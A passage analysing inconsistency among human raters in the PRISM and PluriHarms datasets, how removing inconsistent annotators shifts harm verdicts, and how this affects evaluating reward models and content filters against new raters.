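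To look for instability in individual raters' judgements, Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same person had given to identical or similar material. In PRISM, one user rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people had rated three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. A person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. This may be instability, but the person may also have known little about reactors and thought the second request was about efficiency.

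It is unclear how often such inconsistency occurs in PRISM because the published figures conflict. Only 20% of the compared pairs reportedly differed by 15 points or more, yet the average difference was 23.7 points. For both to be true, the pairs in that 20% would have to differ by almost 60 points on average, but the 44 of them with exactly the same prompt and answer differed by an average of 35.

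Inconsistent raters also gave different ratings on average. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. (The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of removing these people too. If both halves rated equally many prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.)

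Some of the verdicts could have changed by chance, since removing the same number of people at random would also flip some close votes. The difference in averages could also come from how raters use the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so harsh raters may look more consistent just because they use the top of the scale. Consistency therefore doesn't prove better judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

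A developer who removes inconsistent raters from the training pool but not from the test pool could mistake the effect of that cleaning for a failure to generalise to new people. Even a filter that perfectly reproduced the remaining raters' majority verdicts would disagree with the majority of the full training pool on 18.6% of prompts. If it were tested on an uncleaned pool of new raters with the same mix of people, much of its disagreement with them would come from the cleaning, not from the raters being new.

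Applying the same rule to both pools removes this mismatch, but the result then holds only for new people who would pass the same check, much as the second test of the GPT-3 explanation filter holds only for people who would pass its exam. Agreement will probably also be higher, because consistent people are easier to predict. A developer should choose the rule before seeing the filter's scores, and report agreement with the new raters before and after applying it.

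Wiegreffe and colleagues removed raters who lowered the group's agreement. Asking raters to judge a few texts twice, and removing those who contradict themselves, is fairer to careful people with unusual standards. The strict rater who rejects nine in ten repetitive explanations would usually give the same verdict both times and stay in the pool. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, people who consistently misunderstood the instructions would stay too. The developer would need to find them by asking how they interpreted the task.

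Repeated texts also show how closely any filter could match a particular rater. If a rater gives the same yes-or-no verdict on a repeated text 75% of the time, and the two verdicts are independent, then by the reasoning used for agreement between OpenAI's labelers, even a perfect model of the rater would match only 75% to 85% of their verdicts. A filter that agrees with this rater 70% of the time is therefore 5 to 15 points below the maximum, rather than the 30 points suggested by comparing it with 100%.
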